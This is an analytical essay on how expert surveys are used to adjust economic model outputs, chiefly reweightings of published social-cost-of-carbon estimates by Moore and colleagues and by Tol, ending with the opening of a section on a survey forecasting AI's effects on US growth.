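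The effect of a survey's format is hard to separate from the effect of its questions. FEEM interviewed its solar experts in person and asked for a cost per kWh, while Harvard surveyed its experts online and asked about components. Harvard's experts disagreed with one another much more. They may have held more varied views, or FEEM's experts may have stayed close to published figures for the cost per kWh, which was harder to do with Harvard's questions.

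Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, found that when the research budget rose, experts lowered both their median and their most optimistic cost estimates but were just as confident as before. One might have expected them to become less sure, since breakthroughs are hard to predict.

### From ten years to a hundred

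The models relied on these forecasts for much longer than ten years. Bosetti and colleagues assumed that 80% of all future cost reductions would happen by 2030, so each elicited cost for 2030 largely determined the cost for the rest of the century. An error of two percentage points a year in the rate of decline makes the forecast cost wrong by a factor of 1.2 after ten years and 7.4 after a hundred.

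Energy experts' overconfidence over ten years is a good reason to widen experts' ranges for 2100. The energy experts knew their technologies well and had recent prices to work from, while specialists forecasting income or climate damage a century ahead have less information. Accurate ten-year forecasts would have been less informative about forecasts for 2100, because a forecaster can do well for a decade just by assuming that a trend continues.

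The direction of past forecast errors is a poor guide to later ones. Solar module prices rose between 2004 and 2008, then fell to about a quarter of their 2008 level by 2012. A 2004 forecast of slow, steady decline would have looked too optimistic in 2008 and too pessimistic in 2012. A modeller who now cuts every elicited cost to correct for past pessimism is assuming that costs will again fall faster than experts expect, as they did in the 2010s.

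Statistical forecasts have the same weakness over long periods. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production has grown by 60% a year. Both trends fit the past almost perfectly. If both continued from 2024 to 2050, a battery pack would cost about 30 cents per kWh, which would hardly pay for the materials. The paper's forecast for 2050 is $27 per kWh, which would take only four more doublings, or about six years of growth at 60%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on when growth slows, and the past trend contains no information about that.

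## Reweighting 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, used a survey to revise the outputs of models, whereas surveys usually supply the inputs. They collected 1,823 published estimates of the SCC, asked the researchers who had published them what the estimates left out, and reweighted the estimates to match the answers. The mean rose from $132 to $283 per tonne of CO2 (about $1,040 per tonne of carbon). Like the reweighting of GCAM runs for energy research, this required no new model runs. The SCCs in this section are in 2020 dollars per tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, unless marked otherwise.

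### A literature with a long tail

Moore and colleagues screened 2,839 abstracts of peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to 2020 and kept 147 studies. For each estimate, they recorded the social cost of carbon, any range around it and 31 other variables, such as the discount rate and the year of emission. The median paper reported six estimates, but one reported 249. To give each paper equal weight, they made 10 million draws, each time picking a paper at random, then one of its estimates, then a value from that estimate's distribution if it had one.

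Moore and colleagues treated estimates for emissions between 2010 and 2030 as equivalent to 2020, which left 872 estimates from 106 papers. The median was $39 and the mean $132. Statistical tests suggested that the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so a few extreme values can change the average a lot. One of Nordhaus's papers included an estimate of more than $70,000, from a run with a constant discount rate of 0.1%. Including that paper raised the mean by $136, so they dropped the $70,000 figure. They also trimmed the top and bottom 0.1% of values.

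They tested two other weighting schemes, one that gave less weight to papers with overlapping authors and one that gave more weight to often-cited papers. They describe the results as similar, which is true of the middle of the distribution. But across all emission years, weighting by citations raised the 95th percentile from $623 to $1,046, and the mean depends heavily on the tail.

Moore and colleagues also calculated how much each variable contributed to the differences between estimates. Of the variance that their variables explained, 25% came from discounting and 24% from the choice of integrated assessment model and the treatment of model uncertainty. Lasting damage to economic growth accounted for 13% and the representation of the climate for 7%. The explained variance is only about a third of the total, because the analysis set aside average differences between papers (37%) and left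 another 31% unexplained. Discounting therefore accounts for about 8% of the total. Its true share is probably larger, since the effect of using one low discount rate throughout a paper is counted in the differences between papers.

### What the authors thought was missing

In May 2022 Moore and colleagues invited 176 authors of these papers to an online survey and received 68 replies, of which 48 were complete. Each expert estimated the central SCC in the literature and then gave their own best estimate, all things considered. In the complete replies, the estimates averaged $60 for the literature and $142 for the experts' own best estimate. About 83% of the experts gave a best estimate higher than their figure for the literature.

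The experts then divided the gap among possible causes. On average, they attributed $16 of the $82 to the parameters of the damage function, $13 to limited substitutability (the idea that extra income cannot fully replace things like nature), $9 to the pure rate of time preference, and $8 each to damage tipping points and growth damages. They estimated that better treatment of adaptation would lower the SCC by $5. The experts disagreed a lot about these amounts. In Moore and colleagues' 2023 draft, the median expert gave zero weight to all but four of the causes.

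The question order may have lowered the best estimates, because experts gave an SCC before they saw the list of possible omissions. One respondent commented that allowing for inequality would have raised their answer from $200 to $500. Moore and colleagues corrected that person's figures after exchanging emails, but other respondents may have overlooked something similar without mentioning it.

### From agreement to probability

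The reweighting used the experts' views on nine features that older versions of DICE lack. For each feature, experts said how strongly they agreed that papers including it produce better SCC estimates than papers excluding it. The 2023 draft scored the five answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for the neutral answer, and used the average score as the probability of including the feature.

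| Feature | What it adds to the model | Published estimates with it, out of 1,823 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth system | A newer model of the carbon cycle or of warming | At least 382 | 0.71 |
| Limited substitutability | Harm to things that income cannot fully replace | 60 | 0.70 |
| Climate tipping points | Abrupt changes such as thawing permafrost | 50 | 0.68 |
| Damage tipping points | A sudden, permanent loss of output past a threshold | 168 | 0.63 |
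| Distributional weights | More weight on a dollar lost by poorer people | 117 | 0.63 |
| Growth damages | Lasting effects of warming on output | 122 | 0.62 |
| Epstein–Zin preferences | Risk aversion that is separate from discounting | 77 | 0.61 |
| Model uncertainty | Extra caution when the probabilities are unknown | 42 | 0.60 |
| Learning | Policy that responds to new information | 108 | 0.59 |

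The published version replaced this scoring with a Bayesian model. The model assumes that each expert assigns a probability to the feature being beneficial, that the five answers correspond roughly to fifths of the scale from 0 to 1, and that these probabilities vary around a common value. The average probabilities hardly changed and ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

Both methods treat experts' agreement that a feature improves papers as a probability that it belongs in the model. If every expert had answered neutrally about climate tipping points because they had no opinion, the simple score would have been 0.5. Only about 2% of the literature includes tipping points, so the reweighting would have made them about 25 times as common even though no expert favoured them. The experts' actual answers gave a score of 0.68, so most of the increase from 2% comes from the scale, which scores a neutral answer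 as 0.5.

Some experts gave neutral answers for other reasons. One did so for most features because the evidence was not good enough yet, but still thought the features were important to develop. Another found this part of the survey "too ambiguous to be meaningfully interpreted".

The scoring can also give a feature too little weight. If every expert agreed, but not strongly, that a newer climate model is better than an outdated one, a quarter of the draws would still use the outdated one. Distributional weights are partly an ethical choice, and as with Weitzman's discount rates, it is unclear what it would mean for such a choice to have a 63% probability.

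### One draw through one tree

Moore and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a random sample of the published estimates into final groups, called leaves. At each branch, the algorithm picks 10 of the 31 variables at random and splits the estimates by whichever one best separates high SCCs from low ones. Moore and colleagues built 500 trees and kept 403, removing those with few branches or very large leaves.

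Moore and colleagues then ran about 1,800 draws through the forest. Each draw combined a discount rate from Drupp and colleagues' survey with a choice to include or exclude each of the nine features. Moore and colleagues chose the remaining settings themselves and kept them the same in every draw. These included publication in 2020, a declining discount rate, and uncertainty in all the model parameters they had recorded.

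Moore and colleagues' working paper follows one draw through two of the trees. The draw has a discount rate of 3% and includes damage tipping points, growth damages, limited substitutability and learning. In tree 149 it ends in a leaf with 18 estimates from six papers. To reach that leaf, an estimate must:

- be for emissions before 2050
- include growth damages
- come from a paper published in 2012 or later
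- count harms without a market price
- use a discount rate of at least 2.24% but below 4%

The path doesn't branch on damage tipping points, limited substitutability or learning, so three of the draw's four features didn't affect which estimates the tree selected. In tree 350, the same draw ends in a leaf with 20 estimates from seven papers. That path doesn't branch on the discount rate or any of the four features. It selects estimates by year of emission, uncertainty about productivity growth, and the absence of Epstein–Zin preferences and distributional weights.

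Each leaf supplies a distribution of SCCs. For each draw, Moore and colleagues took the quantile average of the 403 distributions, then pooled the results across all draws. Quantile averaging is less worrying here than with experts, because the trees differ mainly through random sampling.

Features that experts rated highly do not always have much influence. Experts ranked limited substitutability and climate tipping points second and third, but both are among the 11 least important of the forest's 31 variables. Few published estimates include them, so the trees seldom split on them.

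The final distribution has a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. The median is fairly close to EPA's $157. The upper tails differ more, with a 27% chance of an SCC above $350 compared with 17% in EPA's distribution.

### Combinations that nobody has modelled

With the probabilities in the table, the average draw includes between five and six of the nine features. Most published papers add only one or two to a simpler model. Many draws therefore have no close match in the literature, and the forest returns an average of estimates that partly match them. It cannot show the joint effect of growth damages, tipping points and distributional weights if no paper has included all three.

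Moore and colleagues also tried a regression, which gave a much higher mean of $633 and a median of $463. The regression starts from how much the SCC changes when researchers add each feature to the same model. Several features raise the SCC by around 50%, and distributional weights more than double it. Because the regression uses the logarithm of the SCC, it multiplies these effects. Five features that each add 50% would raise the SCC by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A random forest built from papers with one or two of those features would give a factor between 1.5 and 2.25.

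Some of these effects do multiply. If a new climate model gives more warming per tonne and a new damage function gives more damage per degree, the SCC rises by the product of the two. But modellers often use damage tipping points as a simplified version of the abrupt changes that climate tipping points describe, so multiplying those effects counts some of the harm twice. The regression also depends on papers that set out to study a particular feature, and Moore and colleagues suspect that such papers are easier to publish when the feature has a large effect. The forest therefore probably understates the combined effect of the features, and the regression may well overstate it.

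The design of the forest also affects the estimate. The 2023 draft used the same studies and survey, but its forest predicted a single value for each draw and then added a random error, which gave a mean of $467. The three methods give means of $283, $467 and $633 from nearly the same evidence, and the 5–95% range around $283 does not include the uncertainty about which method to use.

### Too little response to the discount rate

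One way to test the forest is to change one input while holding the others fixed. In the working paper, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the mean SCC from $241 to $322, an increase of only a third. In EPA's calculations, lowering the near-term rate from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly tripled the SCC. The forest also responds weakly to the damage function. Replacing the DICE function with Howard and Sterner's raises the mean from $269 to $308, although Howard and Sterner's function gives losses several times as large at 3°C.

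The literature's mean discount rate is 3.4%, while Drupp and colleagues' respondents recommended 2.3% on average. The forest probably raises the SCC by less than this difference warrants. One reason is that leaves like the one in tree 350 mix estimates with high and low discount rates. Another is that features and discount rates are correlated in the literature. Estimates with growth damages are often very high, and they use an average discount rate of 4.65%, compared with 3.44% for estimates with none of the nine features. Few published estimates combine growth damages with a rate of 2%, so when a draw does, the forest relies partly on estimates with higher rates.

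Moore and colleagues attribute a large part of the increase over a DICE-like model's estimate to discounting. But that step in their breakdown also replaces a constant rate with a declining one, so it does not isolate the effect of the lower rates.

The draws also omit any link between views on discounting and views on model structure. Moore and colleagues drew the nine features from a joint distribution, which can keep some of the links between them, but took the discount rates from a separate survey of different people. Respondents in that survey who expected environmental goods to become scarcer had recommended lower rates, and limited substitutability builds the same concern into the model. A draw that combines the two counts the scarcity twice, which overstates the SCC. Asking the authors surveyed about model structure for a discount rate as well would have avoided this.

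### Authors judging their own field

Few people understand these models as well as the researchers who use them, but those researchers also have a stake in the features they have studied. Moore and colleagues found that experts who had published more on a feature were no more likely to say it improved estimates. However, those experts did attribute more of the gap between $60 and $142 to the feature when it was growth damages, Epstein–Zin preferences or distributional weights.

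To check for non-response bias, Moore and colleagues compared the 48 respondents who gave their names (not the same 48 who gave complete answers) with the other 128 authors they had invited. The two groups did not differ significantly in location, sex, career stage, publication record, discount rates or published SCCs, but the named respondents had written more papers aimed at improving the models' empirical basis. Anonymous and named respondents gave similar best estimates, as did early and late respondents, so there was no clear sign that people exaggerated to influence the result.

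These checks are only partly reassuring. The group of 128 includes the anonymous respondents, which blurs the comparison, and an author's published SCCs may differ from the SCC the author believes in. Some authors also declined because they reject the exercise. One who had worked with DICE wrote that the SCC could be 10 or 10,000, and another objected to using integrated assessment models as a basis for policy at all. The $142 figure doesn't reflect their doubts, and it also depends on who replied. The few women in the survey gave an average best estimate of $288, compared with $130 for the men.

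### Whether $142 and $283 agree

The reweighted mean is twice the experts' own best estimate. Moore and colleagues explain this by arguing that experts underestimated the literature's mean but judged well how much it needed correcting. The experts' best estimate is 2.4 times their estimate for the literature, and the reweighted mean is 2.1 times the literature's actual mean of $132. Moore and colleagues call the similarity of these ratios striking, given how differently the two results were produced.

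The explanation is plausible for the $60, since many experts probably had in mind the US government's figure of about $50 or had not read the papers with the highest estimates. But the explanation assumes that experts were surer of the ratio than of the level. An expert who gives a best estimate of $142 may stand by it regardless of the literature's mean, and on learning that the mean was already $132, might conclude that it was about right.

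The agreement also holds only for means. The reweighting raised the median from $39 to $185, a factor of 4.7. In the 2023 draft, the median of the experts' distributions rose from $34 for the literature to $85 for their best estimates, a factor of 2.5. The two results are not fully independent either, because the same experts gave the best estimates and rated the nine features.

### Estimates that nobody published

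Reweighting cannot restore results that researchers never published. *Selective reporting and the social cost of carbon* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2015) examined 809 estimates from 101 studies and found that estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero were less likely to be reported than those whose interval lies entirely above zero. An uncertain estimate therefore tends to be reported only if it is high, which raises the mean of the published estimates. The evidence of selective reporting was stronger for peer-reviewed journals, the only source Moore and colleagues used.

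In the 2014 working-paper version, Havránek and colleagues put the corrected mean between zero and $130 per tonne of carbon, or up to about $35 per tonne of CO2, in 2010 prices for emissions in 2015. They describe this correction as imprecise. High SCCs could also have wide ranges without selective reporting, since a low discount rate increases both the estimate and its spread. However, the association remained when they controlled for differences in study design and for the asymmetry of the intervals.

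Moore and colleagues reply that the usual tests for publication bias suit measurements of a single true effect, whereas many SCC papers only explore what happens when an assumption changes. They measure publication bias by the gap between the experts' two figures, and by that measure published estimates are too low. But the gap mainly shows what the experts think the published models omit. It is weak evidence on whether low results went unpublished, which could have happened even if the models do have those omissions.

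Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, updates his meta-analysis and also suspects an upward bias. His central estimate is about $200–250 per tonne of CO2, or $700–900 per tonne of carbon, although the abstract appears to swap the two units. He attributes the rise in estimates over time to changing ethical views, and suggests that publication and citation bias may have added to it. He also finds that a fairly small network of authors in a few countries dominates the literature. Moore and colleagues drew their estimates and their experts from that literature, so their survey is a poor check on any assumptions that researchers in the field share.

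## Replacing the literature's assumptions by regression: Tol's meta-emulation

Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, also adjusted published estimates of the SCC to match outside views of their assumptions, but he used regression lines instead of a random forest. He estimated how the SCC varies with three assumptions, then shifted the published distribution to show what it would be if the literature had used other values. In the version published in *Energy Economics* in December 2025, Tol concludes that published estimates are too low by $29 per tonne of carbon at the median and $139 at the 95th percentile, or $8 and $38 per tonne of CO2. Moore and colleagues' reweighting raised the median by $146 per tonne of CO2. Unless marked otherwise, SCCs in this section are per tonne of carbon (tC), for 2025 emissions in 2024 dollars.

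### One line for each percentile

Tol used 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. Their mean is around $400/tC, and the most common values lie between $75 and $100. For each estimate he took the year of publication, ρ, η and the assumed economic effect of 2.5°C of warming. He gave more weight to better papers and to the estimates their authors favoured.

An ordinary regression fits a line through the mean, while a quantile regression fits a line that leaves a chosen share of the estimates below it. For the 95th percentile, the fit penalises each dollar an estimate lies above the line 19 times as heavily as each dollar below it. Tol fitted 19 such lines, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The table shows how three of these percentiles and the mean respond to each assumption, with standard errors in brackets.

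| Change in the SCC, $/tC | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ higher by one percentage point | −11 (3) | −66 (8) | −329 (154) | −206 (21) |
| η higher by 1 | −15 (6) | −76 (14) | −116 (276) | −139 (36) |
| Loss at 2.5°C larger by 1% of GDP | +1 (0.6) | +20 (1.4) | +122 (29) | +14 (5) |

The high estimates respond most because most of them count damage in the distant future, which a small change in ρ can greatly shrink or enlarge. They are also the least certain, and at the 95th percentile the effect of η is smaller than its standard error.

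The lines are based on less information than the number of estimates suggests. The regression for the mean has 902 observations, presumably in part because many papers do not report all three assumptions, and explains only 12% of the variation. Straight lines also fit badly at high values of ρ. For a paper from 2024 with a ρ of 4%, an η of 1.5 and a 2% loss at 2.5°C, the line for the mean gives an SCC of about −$135/tC, although heavier discounting normally shrinks the present value of future damage towards zero without turning it into a benefit.

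### A shift that uses only the average opinion

To replace one assumption, Tol compares how often each value x occurs in the literature, F(x), with how often it occurs in a survey or meta-analysis, P(x). He prints the adjustment as

new percentile = old percentile + β × sum over x of (F(x) − P(x)) × x

where β is the coefficient for that percentile. With these definitions the sign is wrong. If experts are more patient than the literature, their average ρ is lower, so the sum is positive. Since β is negative, the formula would lower the SCC, although greater patience should raise it. The results that Tol reports go in the right direction, so the slip is probably only in the text. The bracket should contain P(x) − F(x).

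With that correction the formula becomes much simpler. The sum of P(x) × x is the experts' mean, and the sum of F(x) × x is the literature's mean, so

shift = β × (experts' mean − literature's mean)

No other feature of the experts' answers affects the shift. Dividing the shifts in the median SCC by the coefficient of −66 therefore recovers the differences in mean ρ:

| Source of the views on ρ | Shift in the median SCC | Mean ρ below the literature's by |
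|---|---|---|
| Experts on carbon pricing | +$21/tC | 0.3 points |
| Philosophers | +$56/tC | 0.85 points |
| Experiments on individual choices | +$90/tC | 1.4 points |

The other percentiles imply the same differences. For the experts on carbon pricing, the shifts of $3 at the 5th percentile and $104 at the 95th both correspond to 0.3 points. For η, Tol also used a 2015 meta-analysis by Tomáš Havránek and colleagues. Using it lowers the SCC by $14 at the 20th percentile, $52 at the median and $94 at the 90th. Each reduction is the coefficient at that percentile times 0.69.

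A panel of economists who all choose a ρ of 1% therefore produces the same SCC distribution as a panel split between 0% and 2%. In an integrated assessment model, the split panel would give a wider distribution and a higher mean. Dong and colleagues measured this difference in means, the Weitzman premium, which a linear emulator sets to zero.

In the working-paper version of their survey of philosophers, Nesje and colleagues report a mean ρ of 0.9% but a median of zero, because a few philosophers chose high values. The mean lies outside the range of the middle half of the answers. If Tol's formula used the philosophers' median instead of the mean, the shift in the median SCC would roughly double, from $56 to $115/tC.

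With a curved relationship, disagreement would have some effect on the SCC. In *Trends and biases*, Tol fitted a curve for the mean SCC, with coefficients of −265 on ρ and +41.9 on ρ² (in 2010 dollars). On that curve, the split panel's mean SCC is $42/tC higher than the unanimous panel's. But the curve turns upwards at a ρ of about 3.2%, so it gives a higher SCC at 8%, the highest answer in the 2018 discounting survey, than at zero. Tol notes that in a single model the SCC is closer to inversely proportional to ρ. He could not use that form because some papers set ρ at zero.

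### Whose views these are

The label "Drupp" in Tol's results refers to Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt (2022), in *Pricing Carbon*, not to the 2018 survey of discounting specialists. They invited 2,106 researchers who had written papers on carbon pricing and received 574 replies, 445 of which recommended a carbon price. They also asked for rough views on several likely influences on the price, including discounting. Tol also takes a distribution of η from them, but their description of that question doesn't mention η, so the origin of those figures is unclear.

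The same experts had already recommended a uniform global carbon price, averaging $50 per tonne of CO2 for 2020 and $92 for 2030. The mean SCC in Tol's data is about $109 per tonne of CO2 for 2025, and substituting the experts' ρ would raise it to roughly $127. The gap is large, although a recommended carbon price need not equal the SCC, since experts may allow for what is politically feasible. Drupp and colleagues also found that the recommended prices depended far less on ρ than they would in a standard model. Meta-emulation has to assume that experts would accept the carbon price a model derives from their views on discounting, but Drupp and colleagues point out that they may not.

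The experiments come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Jindrich Matousek and colleagues. If the philosophers' mean is 0.9%, the shifts imply a mean of about 1.75% for the literature and 0.4% for the experiments. The last figure is surprisingly low, because people choosing between money now and money later in experiments usually look much more impatient. A rate of 40% recorded as 0.4 and misread as 0.4% would produce such a figure, though Tol's paper does not settle whether this happened. Until someone checks, the $90 shift is the least reliable of the three.

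### Why the overall percentile can move differently

Each coefficient describes a percentile among estimates that share the same assumptions. Tol applies it to the percentile of the whole literature, which mixes papers with different assumptions. These two percentiles can respond very differently to a change in assumptions.

In a hypothetical literature, half the papers use a ρ of 1% and report SCCs spread evenly between $100 and $300. The other half use 3% and report SCCs spread evenly between $0 and $100. If experts agree that ρ should be 1%, one percentage point below the literature's mean, the correct new distribution is the first group's.

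| | Whole literature | After the linear shift | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10 | $62.50 | $110 |
| Median | $100 | $175 | $200 |
| 95th percentile | $280 | $377.50 | $290 |
| Mean | $125 | $200 | $200 |

At the 95th percentile, the conditional line falls by $97.50 for each point of ρ, from $290 in the first group to $95 in the second. But the highest estimates in the whole literature come from papers with a low ρ, so moving the other papers to 1% hardly raises the upper end of the distribution. The linear shift gives $377.50, more than any paper in the example reports. The shift is correct for the mean because the mean of the whole literature is the average of the group means, but a percentile of the whole literature need not be the average of the group percentiles.

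The size and direction of the error in Tol's results depend on how the assumptions are spread across the real literature, but the example suggests that his 95th-percentile figure of $139 warrants more caution than his median of $29.

An analyst could make better use of the same 19 lines by drawing one expert's ρ and η, drawing a percentile at random, reading the SCC from that percentile's line, and repeating this many times. In the example, every draw would have a ρ of 1%, and the results would reproduce the first group exactly. Disagreement among experts would also widen the distribution, as it should.

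### Standard errors and the pull of the nearest survey

Tol gives the variance of each shift as

variance = σ² × sum over x of (F(x) − P(x))² × x²

where σ is the standard error of β. This would be right if every value of x had its own independent coefficient. They all share one, so any error in it moves every term together, and the variance should be σ² times the square of the difference in means. Consider a literature split evenly between a ρ of 1% and 3%, and experts split evenly between 0% and 4%. The means are equal, so the shift is exactly zero whatever the coefficient. The printed formula gives it a standard error of about $20/tC at the median. In other cases the printed formula gives too small an error, and sorting the same answers into finer categories shrinks it further without adding any information.

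Neither version accounts for the survey's sample size. With the corrected formula, the philosophers' shift of $56/tC has a standard error of about $6.50/tC. Only about 11 philosophers gave a value for ρ. If their answers varied as much as those of the economists in the 2018 survey, the standard error of their mean would be 0.44 points, which adds an error of $29/tC. The shift would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

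Tol uses these standard errors to combine the sources by inverse-variance weighting, which weights each source in proportion to 1 divided by its squared standard error. This is the best way to average independent, unbiased measurements of one quantity. Tol reports that the combined result is very similar to the one from the carbon-pricing experts, whose confidence interval is the narrowest. With all three assumptions changed, the combined shift is $5/tC at the 5th percentile, $29 at the median and $139 at the 95th, with standard errors of $2, $5 and $105.

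The narrow interval comes mainly from the formula and has little to do with the quality of the carbon-pricing survey. With the corrected formula, the standard error is proportional to the shift itself, so the source closest to the literature always gets the most weight. For the three shifts for ρ, the carbon-pricing experts get 84% of the weight and the combined shift is $28/tC, compared with $56/tC for a plain average. A survey whose mean matched the literature's exactly would have a standard error of zero and would receive all the weight, however few people had answered it. The printed formula has the same tendency, because its terms shrink as the two sets of frequencies become more alike.

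The sources also measure different quantities. Philosophers and economists said how a government should treat future generations, while the experiments measured private choices over short periods. The three shifts share a coefficient, so their errors are not independent. Tol finds it hard to choose between the sources. He calls the two expert surveys small and unrepresentative, and the meta-analyses either old or restricted to a narrow set of studies. He objects partly that the surveys do not represent the general population, which neither set out to do. An equally weighted pool would at least show how much the answer depends on whose values count.

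### Changing two assumptions together

When Tol replaces ρ and η together, the shift at the median is $29/tC for the carbon-pricing experts and $49/tC for the philosophers. He reports that the separate corrections sum to only $8/tC and $25/tC, and attributes the difference to correlation between the two parameters in the literature and in the surveys.

Correlation can have this effect if the analyst estimates each coefficient separately. Suppose that the true effect of one more point of ρ is to lower the SCC by $60, that one more unit of η lowers it by $80, and that papers with a high ρ tend to use a low η. A regression on ρ alone might put its effect at only $40, because the low η in the same papers partly offsets the high ρ. A regression on η alone might give $50. If experts want both parameters to be one lower, the two separate corrections raise the SCC by a total of $90, but it should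 rise by $140.

Tol's published coefficients come from regressions that include all three assumptions, so each coefficient already controls for the other two. The joint shift should therefore equal the sum of the separate shifts, whatever the correlation. The gap must have another source, such as the use of different regressions for the separate corrections or the loss of respondents who answered only one of the questions.

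Correlation between a respondent's answers should also matter, as it did in Dong and colleagues' sample, where patient people tended to have a low η. But a linear emulator without an interaction term gives the same result whether or not the patient people are also the ones with a low η.

### Regression or random forest

Tol criticises Moore and colleagues for leaving out books, reports and papers from before 2000 or after 2020. Reports are particularly influential in policy. Tol's database has three times as many papers as theirs. It also has nearly eight times as many estimates, but that difference means less because a few papers can supply thousands of them. In *Trends and biases*, Tol reports that 20 papers from 2021 alone contributed 5,458 estimates, as faster computers let researchers publish more sensitivity tests.

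The second criticism, about small cells, is stronger. Among the estimates that Moore and colleagues treat as equivalent to 2020, each of the nine model features appears in only 4 to 15 papers. A regression faces the same scarcity, but its standard errors make the problem visible, whereas a random forest would have returned a number without that warning. Tol found 579 estimates in which warming directly slows economic growth, too few for a quantile regression. When he regressed the mean SCC on the size of the growth effect, he had 38 observations and got a coefficient of −1,271 with a standard error of 1,188.

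Tol also argues that regression extrapolates better than a random forest, which can only average existing estimates. But a regression line continues in the same direction beyond those estimates even if the SCC does not, as the negative value at a ρ of 4% shows.

Regression seems to capture discounting better. Lowering ρ by four points raises the mean by $824/tC, or about $225 per tonne of CO2. Moore and colleagues' forest raised it by $81 when the discount rate fell by the same amount. Different price levels and emission years explain some of the gap, but probably less than half. Every line in the regression includes ρ, while some of the forest's trees don't use the discount rate.

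The forest's main advantage is that it uses 31 variables and can capture cases where one feature matters more in the presence of another. Tol agrees that the additional features are important but doubts that there are enough observations to estimate their effect on the mean, let alone on each percentile. By leaving them out, he assumes that the literature represents tipping points, inequality and limited substitutability often enough, which most of Moore and colleagues' respondents denied. This probably explains much of the difference between the two corrections. Tol also says that Moore and colleagues focus on the central tendency, but they too produced a full distribution.

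An interactive version of the emulator lets users enter their own views on ρ in a simplified form, and adding a new survey takes little work. The 2025 version of the database described in Tol (2024) adds more estimates and a field recording whether a study is stochastic. The regressions could eventually include that field as another structural feature.

### Capping estimates by ability to pay

The regressions also depend on how Tol handles extreme estimates. He follows an earlier rule, which *Trends and biases* sets out in 2010 dollars. Estimates up to $1,141/tC get full weight, those above $7,609/tC get none, and the weight falls linearly in between. This weighting thins the distribution's upper tail before he emulates its 95th percentile.

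Winsorizing replaces every value above a threshold with the threshold itself. Analysts usually set the threshold at an arbitrary percentile, but Tol (2025), in *Conceptual winsorizing*, derives two thresholds from what an SCC means. If the SCC is what people would pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, it cannot exceed their income divided by their emissions (the printed formula inverts this ratio). For the world in 2019, that limit was $11,571/tC. If the SCC is a proposed carbon tax, the second threshold is the rate at which it would raise as much as all existing taxes. Governments collected 13.8% of world income in taxes, which puts this threshold at about $1,600/tC.

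Tol applies the thresholds country by country and averages the results by each country's share of emissions. With two equal emitters and thresholds of $400 and $1,500, an estimate of $1,000 counts as $700, the average of $400 and $1,000. An estimate of $1 million counts as $950. The effect on the published literature, in 2015 dollars for 2019 emissions, is large:

| | Mean SCC | Standard error | Median |
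|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2,434/tC | $7,852 | $128/tC |
| Capped by ability to pay | $375/tC | $23 | $128/tC |
| Capped by total tax revenue | $221/tC | $6 | $128/tC |

Estimates run up to $200 million/tC, so the mean is almost meaningless without a cap. The cap based on ability to pay is a reasonable way to screen out models that have broken down, although its logic is imperfect. The SCC is the harm from one more tonne, and someone can place a very high value on avoiding that tonne without being able to pay as much for every tonne. As Tol shows, a tax near the threshold would also cut emissions sharply, which raises income per tonne and loosens the cap.

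The cap based on tax revenue is harder to defend. The size of the public sector does not measure the damage from warming, and Tol calls this constraint the more arbitrary of the two. It is also tightest in countries that collect little tax, at $57/tC in Iraq and $415/tC in China, compared with $1,511/tC in the United States. Poor people's inability to pay therefore lowers the global SCC, whereas distributional weights raise it, a conflict Tol leaves for later work. Choosing the tax cap over the income cap lowers the mean by $154/tC, more than twice the roughly $66/tC by which adopting the carbon-pricing experts' view of ρ would raise it.

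## AI and US economic growth to 2050

Tol had to infer from published results how the SCC would change under different assumptions, as did Moore and colleagues. A survey can instead ask each expert for a forecast under each of several assumptions, and for the probability that each assumption holds. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this for artificial intelligence and the US economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues calculated that almost none of the disagreement about growth comes from disagreement about AI.

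### Who answered

The survey covered five groups: economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Karger and colleagues mostly report the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts". The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

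Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. Removing people who did not meet their criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers had hoped to recruit 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, but recruited two.

| | Economists who took part | Economists invited |
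|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |

To correct for this, they reweighted the economists by experience and region using raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, which RFF applied to its growth paths. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest. If experience and region are unrelated in the sample, the 69 weighted economists give about as much statistical precision as 40 equally weighted ones.

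Reweighting left the economists' overall growth forecast at 2.5% but lowered their forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. It also lowered the share of adults they expected to be working or looking for work under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. So senior and North American economists seem to expect less growth from rapid AI progress and more people leaving work. But reweighting cannot correct for differences between economists who will spend eight hours on a survey and equally experienced ones who will not.

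### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The descriptions did not cover how widely people would use AI.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews like a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
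| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human does better |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best overall match. Before answering, they saw the average forecast from an earlier panel, which gave the rapid scenario 22%. This may have influenced them, although every group's forecast for that scenario was lower.

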